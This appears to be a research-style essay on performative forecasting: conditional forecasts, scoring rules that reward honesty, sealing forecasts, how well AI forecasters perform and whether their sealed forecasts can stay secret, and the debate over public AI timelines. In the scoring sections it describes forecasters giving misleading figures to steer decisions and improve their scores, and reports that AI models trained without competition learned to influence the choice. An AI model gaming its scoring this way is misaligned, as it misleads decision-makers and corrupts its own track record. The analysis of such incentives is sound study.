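The method works if the forecast can affect the outcome only by changing which action people take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* defines this property as forecast invariance. Once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference:

P(outcome | action, forecast) = P(outcome | action).

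The paper's main example is a forecast of whether there will be many Covid-19 cases. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the published probability is above 50%. Suppose also that there are always many cases without distancing and never many with it. If the forecaster publishes 80%, or any other figure above 50%, policymakers impose distancing and the true probability is 0%. If the forecaster publishes 20%, or any other figure up to 50%, they do nothing and the true probability is 100%. So no single published probability can be right.

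The forecaster can instead publish two conditional forecasts, a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it. They are right whether policymakers choose distancing and no wave comes, or ignore the forecasts and the wave comes.

The paper proves more generally that if a forecaster knows only which factors influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the listed actions block every route by which the forecast could influence the outcome. It acknowledges that this may be hard to justify in practice.

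### The probabilities that nobody can check

Nobody can observe what would have happened under an action the decision-maker didn't take. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) warns that a decision-maker who always picks the action with the best forecast may encourage misleading forecasts.

Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first action and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely says the first has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the second. The forecaster then expects a better score of about 0.19, because only the accurate forecast for the second action is scored.

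The regulator has a worse version of this problem, because safeguards make the outcome certain. The next table uses the earlier figures, in which safeguards cost $4 million and an incident costs $10 million. All the advisers correctly give a 0% chance of an incident with safeguards.

| Adviser's forecast without safeguards | Models the regulator protects | Adviser's expected score | Regulator's expected cost per model |
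|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (70% or 10%) | The risky third | 0.06 | 2 |
| 70% for a random third, 10% for the rest | A random third | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| 70% for every model | All | 0 | 4 |

You can tell from the record that one adviser's warnings are random, because 30% of the models that adviser describes as fairly safe have incidents. But the adviser who always raises the alarm has a perfect score, even though the regulator would do better with no advice, which gives a loss of 3.

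### Scoring methods that reward honesty

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that this problem is general. Without limits on how readers choose their actions, no ordinary scoring rule always makes honest forecasting the best strategy, even if the outcome is forecast-invariant. Several methods avoid this result, each under its own assumptions.

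One option is to pay the adviser according to how well the decision-maker does. A false alarm about a 10% model gives the regulator a loss of 4 instead of 1, so an adviser who shares that loss has no reason to raise it. This works only if the regulator always takes the action that looks best given the forecast. The adviser could still say 90% instead of 70%, since both lead to safeguards. A small bonus for accuracy also rewards giving the exact figure, but only for the action the regulator takes. The bonus must be worth less than the smallest gap in expected loss between the two actions, here 3, or the adviser may again prefer the easier question. The regulator also has to put a monetary value on every outcome, which is harder for a loss of public trust than for a repair bill.

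Another method subtracts the uncertainty that no forecaster could have avoided. If the adviser gave the same forecast f for n similar models, and a share s of them had incidents, the corrected score is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

For example, if the adviser said 30% for 20 unprotected models and two had incidents, the score is 0.04 − 0.005 = 0.035. A correct forecast has an expected score of zero whether the event is nearly certain or a coin toss, so the adviser neither gains nor loses by steering the regulator towards a predictable outcome. False alarms still go unpunished. The method also needs at least two cases for each action, all with the same true probability, and questions about AI policy rarely meet that condition.

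To penalize false alarms, the regulator has to test them by sometimes taking the action that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that standard schemes give every action some chance of being chosen. The regulator then divides each score by the probability it had assigned to the action it took, so that rare actions count for more. Suppose it takes the worse-looking action 10% of the time. For a model with a true risk of 10%, the adviser now expects a weighted score of 0.09 for honesty and 0.45 for a false alarm.

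With this lottery, the regulator loses an average of 0.3 per model. Sealing one forecast in five at random would reduce the loss to 0.2 and test twice as many of the 70% warnings, because it adds no unnecessary safeguards to the safer models. The weighting is essential for rewarding honest reports. In one example in *Conditional Forecasts*, a third of decisions are random but the scores are unweighted, and a false report still beats an honest one by 0.22 to 0.24.

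*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids the lottery by having at least two forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. Steering the regulator towards an easy question no longer helps, because the question becomes easier for everyone. For each action, the regulator believes whichever forecast is more favourable. If one adviser says 70% when the true probability is 10%, and the other says 10%, the regulator orders no safeguards and the honest adviser expects a score of 0.36.

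Hudson proves that in equilibrium, when no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, the decision-maker takes the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a simulation with eight actions, AI models trained without competition learned to influence the choice, and their forecasts for the full set of actions became less accurate, while models trained to compete kept improving. But two advisers built on the same AI model may share a mistake that neither exposes, and two equally poor advisers would each average a score of zero.

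### When the action reveals hidden facts

Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead if the decision-maker acts on information that the forecaster lacks. Suppose the regulator leaves out safeguards only when a last-minute inspection finds a model safe. The adviser doesn't know the result, but knows that any model without safeguards will have passed. An accurate forecast of the risk under "no safeguards" might then be 2%, even for a type of model with a 70% risk on average. The regulator would be badly wrong to skip the inspection because of the 2% forecast.

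Dynomight makes this argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a critique of Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting on their results. In one example, people bet on the risk of nuclear war if Donald Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The odds would reflect the danger of the no-fly zone and also what bettors inferred from the order about Trump's mood and what else he might do.

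A second example became a real experiment. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and there is a 59% chance that it is the heads coin. Traders bet on whether each coin will land heads, and the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. A day before trading ends, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. Coin A is the better choice at the start, but *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders on the betting site Manifold pushed coin B's price up to about 90%, because they would get their money back if B turned out to be the tails coin. The article considers the set-up artificial and compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a real danger that careful design can limit.

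In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices mislead, but attributes the problem to new information that arrives between the forecast and the decision. He recommends forecasting just before the decision and letting people with inside information take part. The regulator could therefore show the adviser the inspection report, publish the forecast and decide at once. This protects the forecast's meaning, but the forecast comes too late for anyone who needs months to prepare.

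### Actions that the forecast doesn't list

A conditional forecast removes only the influence that works through the choice among the actions it names. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish, so the forecaster can still influence what the professor orders. Similarly, "safeguards" could mean a brief audit or a six-month delay, and an alarming forecast may lead the regulator to choose the delay. Listing more actions prevents this but gives the forecaster more work. Competing forecasters can reduce that work by comparing the two halves of the list and repeating with the better half, which finds the best of 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons.

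People other than the regulator may react too. Suppose the adviser correctly forecasts that a model poses a 35% risk without safeguards, which is too low for the regulator to order any. The laboratory reads the forecast and fixes some faults itself, lowering the risk to 15%. The adviser's forecast is now 20 points too high, and a rival who wrongly forecast 15% in private has a better expected score.

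The COVID-19 pandemic tested conditional forecasting on a large scale. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed 14 published rounds of projections, each with four scenarios. Some scenarios differed in policy, such as vaccination, and others in facts nobody controlled, such as how easily a new variant spread. The researchers judged only 31% of the scenario-weeks (one scenario in one week) close enough to reality for a fair test. Scenarios stayed realistic for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant took over. In several rounds, the researchers lacked the data to tell which scenario had come closest on social restrictions.

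The work was also slow. Each round involved four to nine teams, and an average of five weeks passed between fixing the scenarios and releasing the results. The Omicron variant made one round obsolete before its release. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models afterwards with the conditions that occurred, which would make more of the projections testable. An AI forecaster could do this with little effort if somebody had kept a copy with no information about the outcome.

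### Comparison with sealing

| | Forecast sealed until resolution | Open conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination removed | All of the forecast's own, if nobody learns it early | The part that passes through the listed actions |
| Decision value kept | None for the decision in question | All, if the forecast is honest and arrives in time |
| Share that readers can check | All of it | The probability for one action per question |
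| Burden on the forecaster | One probability, plus keeping it secret | One probability for each action, plus exact definitions of the actions |

Conditional forecasts are most useful in cases where restricting the audience does little. In the earlier example of a bill to regulate AI, showing the forecast only to the minister removed just a fifth of its influence. Publishing two probabilities, one if the minister backs the bill and one if not, would remove the other four fifths, provided the minister can affect the result only through that choice.

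An open conditional forecast is the better choice when one known decision-maker has a few well-defined options, others can see which one it chose, and late advice would do harm. Sealing is better when thousands of investors or several competing laboratories might react in ways that nobody can list. It is also better for checking a warning that always leads to the same precaution, because the open record will never contain a case where the precaution wasn't taken.

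### Releasing the forecast but sealing the action

A forecaster can also combine the two methods by publishing the conditional forecast and sealing a separate forecast of what the decision-maker will do. Suppose the adviser publishes a 70% chance of an incident without safeguards and 0% with them, and seals an 80% chance that the regulator will order safeguards. Together these imply a 0.2 × 70% = 14% chance of an incident. The regulator loses little by not seeing the sealed forecast, because it hardly needs an adviser to predict its own decision. Sealing also keeps the 80% from a laboratory that might otherwise rush out its model to avoid the order.

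Two works are partial precedents for the combination, but neither proposes it, and it is an inference from them. Faust and Wright note that central banks may base their published forecasts on an assumed interest rate path because they don't want to publish forecasts of their own decisions. Hudson uses a separate forecast of the action to shorten the search for the best action.

The same adviser should not make both the conditional forecast and the forecast of the regulator's action. If a model's risk is close to 40%, the regulator is about equally likely to order safeguards or not, and an honest forecast of that decision has an expected score of 0.25. By publishing a risk of 70% instead, the adviser makes safeguards almost certain and improves both scores. A different forecaster should therefore make and seal the action forecast after the conditional forecast is published. Anyone who knows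 the regulator's threshold can still often guess the sealed figure. Pairing the forecasts this way also leaves the conditional forecast untested whenever the regulator orders safeguards, so the regulator would still need to seal some conditional forecasts at random.

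## Which AI forecasts are worth sealing, and can they be kept secret?

On questions that resolve within a few months, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026, they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems forecast public events. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

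Professionals provide a more informative comparison than Cup entrants, who are not necessarily the best forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

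The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate test, but the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It has not found AI systems equal to superforecasters in its own projects, though it admits the sample is small.

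These comparisons provide little evidence about forecasts for 2030. The Cup tests forecasts only four months ahead, and capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting that far ahead.

AI forecasts are also cheap. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Mantic has worked for the British government, and it supplies a large American company with forecasts of regulation in that company's sector. Toby Shevlane, Mantic's co-founder, thinks AI forecasting probably already has a small effect on financial markets, because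 some customers use it when they trade.

That is a seller's guess, but wider use should increase a forecast's influence. A client buys a $10,000 forecast for one major decision, whereas at a few dollars thousands of people can consult the same system before they trade, hire or lobby. If they react in the same direction, their effects add up. The low price also makes a track record easier to build. At $5 each, the 576 sealed forecasts needed to distinguish the two good advisers in the earlier example would cost less than $3,000, though someone would still have to find 576 suitable questions.

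### Sorting questions by who can change the answer

Whether to hide a forecast about AI depends mainly on who could change the outcome after reading it and who would be worse off for not reading it.

| Question | Who can change the outcome | What to do with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What did a model score on a test that its laboratory has run but not published? | Nobody, if the laboratory has committed to the result | Publish |
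| Will any model pass a certain score on a benchmark (a standard test) by a set date? | Laboratories close to that score | Seal at random |
| When will a laboratory release its next model? | The laboratory, and competitors that might make it hurry | Restrict to people who must prepare for the model |
| How much will investors put into AI companies next quarter? | Thousands of investors and lenders | Seal |
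| Will a law on AI pass? | Legislators, lobbyists and campaigners | Publish, but keep it out of the main track record |

A forecast cannot change the result of a test that is already over. It could still affect which results become public, since a laboratory that reads a forecast of 90% may prefer not to announce a score of 80%. The laboratory can rule this out by publishing a hash of the result, with a date for revealing it, before anyone makes a forecast. Questions about finished tests quickly produce a track record that the forecasts haven't influenced, but they test how well an adviser judges today's models, which may be a different skill from predicting next year's.

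The release date of an AI model is easy to influence because one company decides it. But sealing the forecast completely would do harm if the new model is good at finding software flaws, because hospitals and banks need time to repair their systems. Their repairs reduce the damage without moving the release date, so a forecaster can show them the forecast and keep it from the laboratory and its competitors, who have nearly all the influence over the date. A bank that also invests in AI companies should not be shown the forecast.

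Nobody can list everyone who might react to an investment forecast, and a forecast of falling investment may itself frighten investors away. Society loses little if the forecast is sealed, since one trader's profit from early information is largely another's loss. An electricity company that has to plan power lines for data centres would lose more, but the forecaster could show it the forecast in confidence.

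### A benchmark question

Suppose a government institute maintains a set of programming tests for AI models. A test stops being useful once a model scores above 90%, so the institute wants to know which tests will reach that point by 30 June. Preparing a replacement costs $100,000, and not having one ready when it is needed costs $400,000. An accurate adviser puts the chance at 80% for half of the tests and 10% for the other half.

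Without the forecasts, the institute knows only that the average chance is 45%. Doing nothing would cost it an expected $180,000 per test, so it replaces all the tests for $100,000 each. With the forecasts, it replaces only the tests with an 80% chance and accepts an expected loss of $40,000 on each of the others. The average cost falls to $70,000 per test, so sealing the forecasts costs the institute an average of $30,000 per test.

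Publishing every forecast would keep that value, but the forecasts could influence the outcomes used to score them. A laboratory whose model scores 89% in June might train it further to be the first past 90%, or it might relax if the forecast suggests that no competitor is close. The adviser cannot know in advance which reaction is more likely.

The institute does best by sealing forecasts at random, because it has many similar questions and hiding any one forecast costs little. After about 17 sealed forecasts, the adviser's expected lead over someone who always says 45% reaches two standard errors. If the institute seals one forecast in five, it reaches that number after 85 tests, having lost about $0.5 million on the sealed forecasts and saved about $2 million with the rest. The check is worth paying for, because an adviser whose warnings were random would cost the institute an extra $40,000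 per test.

Rewording the question also helps. If the institute asks what a laboratory's next model will score, whenever it comes out, the laboratory cannot change the answer by moving the release by a week. But the answer would not tell the institute when it needs a replacement, so it may have to ask the original question too.

### A legislative question

One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Suppose an adviser forecasts whether one state will do so by the end of the year. An electricity company there is about to spend $5 million preparing a site for a data centre, and it would lose that money if the state passed a ban. If the company waits for the vote and there is no ban, the delay will cost it $2 million.

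The company puts the chance of a ban at 20%. On that estimate, starting now has an expected cost of $1 million and waiting $1.6 million, so it plans to start. The adviser puts the chance at 60%. If that is right, starting has an expected cost of $3 million and waiting $0.8 million, so acting on the forecast saves the company an expected $2.2 million.

Sealing the forecast would give up that saving for a single clean score, when a useful record needs dozens. Showing it only to the electricity company would be hard to defend, because voters and legislators have at least as much interest in the law. Lobbyists would also infer the forecast when work at the site stopped. The adviser should therefore publish the forecast and list its score separately from the sealed ones.

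A conditional forecast would be more useful still. Metaculus offers conditional pairs, in which forecasters answer a question twice, once for each possible answer to another question. The site then cancels the forecast whose condition isn't met. The adviser could say that a ban has a 75% chance if the legislature's committee sends the bill to a vote by October and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The company would then know to watch the committee's decision. The score would still be contaminated, because lobbyists can respond to the 75% by trying to persuade individual legislators.

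An adviser who needs a clean record on legislation can build it by forecasting less important bills. Many states consider similar bills, so the forecasts could stay hidden in randomly chosen states.

### Asking the same model again

A hash hides the text of a forecast, but if the forecast came from a public AI model, anyone can ask the same model the same question. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested how much the answers vary by running its forecasting system five times on each of 50 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The standard deviation between runs averaged about 4 percentage points per question, and it was below 10 points for at least 94% of the questions.

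If the sealed forecast is one such run and an outsider's attempt is another, the two typically differ by 4 × √2, or about 6 points. If the outsider averages five attempts, the difference falls to about 4.4 points. The outsider could then easily tell the earlier regulator's 70% warnings from its 10% forecasts.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found similar consistency on a larger scale. The researchers asked a model three times for a forecast to match each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variation in its answers came from differences between the responses, and the rest came from repeating the request.

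Yes-or-no conclusions are less stable. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave AI research agents the same simulated data several times and asked for a yes-or-no conclusion. Two runs disagreed 12% of the time with Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. With Qwen3-32B, three runs agreed on only 45% of the samples that contained no real pattern and 15% of those with a weak one. An outsider who reruns a model to learn whether its sealed forecast is above or below 50% may therefore guess wrong when the forecast is close to 50%.

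These experiments repeated an identical set-up, but an outsider may not know the adviser's instructions or have its data. Mantic, for example, gives its system paywalled data. Private instructions and data protect the forecast better than a hash does, but decision-makers also lose more when the forecast is sealed, because they cannot get the same information elsewhere.

Adding random noise to the sealed figure does not help, because an outsider who asks the model still gets the estimate without the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points also worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01.

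Sealing a forecast that is easy to reproduce withholds little from decision-makers, but it also does little to protect the track record, because others can ask the model the same question. A regulator could forbid its own staff to ask about sealed questions, but it could hardly forbid the laboratories it regulates to do so.

### When different models agree

An outsider may not even need the same model. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models from different companies forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943. Averaging all seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over a typical single model, because the forecasts differed so little. Football may exaggerate the agreement, since any model will give Brazil a high chance of beating a much weaker team.

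In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at Mantic looked for the best combination of models to forecast a more varied set of 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. Their best combination of five forecasts used two from their own model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

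The same result matters for secrecy. If an adviser seals a forecast from GPT-5, people could still learn most of it from Gemini. A privately trained model is harder to imitate, and in this study it was also valuable to the team.

Models may also agree because they read the same sources. Good Judgment argues that an AI forecast anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. If one company publishes a forecast and traders follow it, the new price can affect the sealed forecasts other AI systems make the next day.

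### A laboratory that forecasts itself

Some laboratories that build AI models, including xAI and Google DeepMind, have also entered forecasting systems on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard. If such a laboratory's system forecasts whether the laboratory will release its next model by June, the system may have access to internal plans, and the managers who can read its forecast also decide the release date. A good score might reflect skill, inside information or a release decision made to match the forecast.

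Publishing a hash would not show which of these explanations is correct. An outside organization could keep the forecast in escrow, but the laboratory's staff could still read it if the model runs on the laboratory's own computers. The simplest rule is to leave questions about a laboratory's own products out of its forecasting record. Its managers can still use internal forecasts to plan the release.

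Mantic's American client is in a similar position if it lobbies on the regulations it pays Mantic to forecast. A forecast that a rule will probably pass could lead the company to lobby harder against the rule. Publishing a list of recipients, as suggested earlier, would let readers discount such cases.

### Copies in logs and training data

An AI forecast is harder to keep secret than a sealed handwritten note because it usually leaves several copies. In Schröder and colleagues' system, each request goes through OpenRouter, which passes it to the company running the model. The system then stores the exact prompt, the raw answer and a record of any tools the model used. This suits the open archive the researchers wanted, but an adviser using the same set-up for a secret forecast would have to trust OpenRouter, the model's provider and whoever runs the database.

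Web searches can also reveal the subject of a forecast. If a system suddenly looks up the voting history of every member of a state committee, the search company has a good idea of what somebody is forecasting. The safest arrangement is to run a downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection and give it documents that the adviser collected beforehand. This makes the forecasts somewhat less accurate. In the World Cup test, web access improved the Brier score by about 0.023.

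A forecast that stays sealed for years could also leak through later training. If a provider trains its next model on stored conversations, that model might repeat the forecast, or the reasoning behind it, to someone who asks about the same event. Deleting the conversation after training does not remove what the model learned from it.

### Making the forecast after the event

With an AI system, there need not be a secret text. Before the event, the adviser saves a copy of the model, the documents it may read, the questions and the exact instructions, and publishes a hash of the package. After resolution, an auditor runs the model and scores its answers. Nobody can have reacted to the forecast, because it did not exist until the outcome was known.

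Start-ups already do something similar for practice. According to the Hindustan Times, they give their systems snapshots of old data and rerun past questions as often as they like to learn from mistakes. A track record needs stricter rules, so the adviser has to fix the number of runs in advance to avoid repeating the test until the answers look good. The model must also predate the event. Schröder and colleagues warn that telling a newer model to forecast from an earlier date does not ensure that it ignores later information.

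The method still depends on nobody running the saved package early. It also requires a copy of the model. For most commercial systems, only the provider has a copy, and it may retire the model before the question resolves. Copies of models that anyone can download are easy to keep, but outsiders can ask those models the same questions.

### What platforms and forecasters do now

Metaculus hides some forecasts for a different purpose. According to its *FAQ*, the site hides the community's combined forecast for a while after a question opens because the first few predictions might otherwise influence later ones. The combined forecast appears long before most questions resolve, so people who can change the outcome can still see it. The site leaves bots out of this forecast by default, and it no longer lets users create private questions.

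Metaculus recognizes that a question can tempt people to influence the outcome, so it avoids questions that would reward illegal or harmful acts. This would presumably exclude a question about whether somebody will sabotage a data centre, but not one about a model's release date.

Other projects publish AI forecasts openly. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows probabilities and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, including some for questions that had not yet resolved. Schröder and colleagues use hashes to show that nobody has altered their published data, rather than to keep forecasts secret. Forecasts that Mantic sells to a single client are restricted, and outsiders cannot score them unless Mantic or the client releases them.

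None of the works cited here describes a laboratory, research institute or government that seals its forecasts of AI progress until they resolve. That is weak evidence that nobody does, because an organization could keep sealed forecasts without announcing them, though outsiders couldn't use a record they didn't know about to decide whom to trust.

Employers sometimes keep forecasts quiet. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year prediction of AI progress, and promised a sequel. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later and limited what he could say in public, and that the sequel did not appear. This kept the forecast from the public but left no dated text that anyone could score later.

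### The dispute over public AI timelines

After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has kept revising its dates in public. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that a December 2025 update moved fully autonomous coding from 2027 into the 2030s, though Kokotajlo's personal estimate was around 2030, and put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2034. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines that milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

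Publishing a forecast lets critics examine its reasoning as well as its date. According to The Independent, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, dismissed the scenario as science fiction. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, disagreed with the timeline but thought the scenario started important discussions about reducing the risks. If the project had sealed the scenario until 2028, critics could not have challenged its assumptions while there was still time to correct them.

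Open forecasts can also build a record. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge, lists both successes and misses in the 2021 forecast. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as predicted, and the expected rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. The 2021 forecast probably had little effect on events because few people outside the field were paying attention, but it is much harder to assume the same of *AI 2027*.

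Frequent revisions make it easy to remember only the version that turned out best. Metaculus avoids this by scoring each forecast for as long as it stands. If the AI Futures Project's dates were scored the same way, the estimates of 2027, 2030 and 2028 would all count.

The main reason to publish a forecast is that people can't act on a warning they can't read. The AI Futures Project proposed rules for American AI companies in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. A senator can question a witness about a published forecast but can't tell from a hash what a sealed one predicts.

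Public timelines might also speed up the race they describe. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American model and stays close behind in a race with the United States. A politician who reads this may decide that the United States has to move faster. According to Antena 3, JD Vance was talking about the race with China when he appeared to refer to the scenario. Early dates may also attract investment, as the first section described.

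Beyond that remark, there is little evidence that the scenario has sped up the race. US chip export restrictions began more than two years before it came out, and laboratories knew about their competitors without it. An early date may also lead readers to support regulation or a pause.

Researchers can't tell whether the project's forecasts influence investment or policy just by checking what changed after each revision. The project revises its dates in response to news about AI, and investors and politicians see the same news. If spending rose after the project moved a date closer, the news could have caused both.

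The possible acceleration is too uncertain to justify keeping a warning about the next few years secret, since secrecy would certainly prevent it from being heard. The AI Futures Project could still leave out technical details that would help competitors more than the public. It could also seal a random selection of narrower forecasts, such as benchmark scores, and use them to show how good its judgement is. The best candidates for sealing are questions on which the published scenario gives little guidance.
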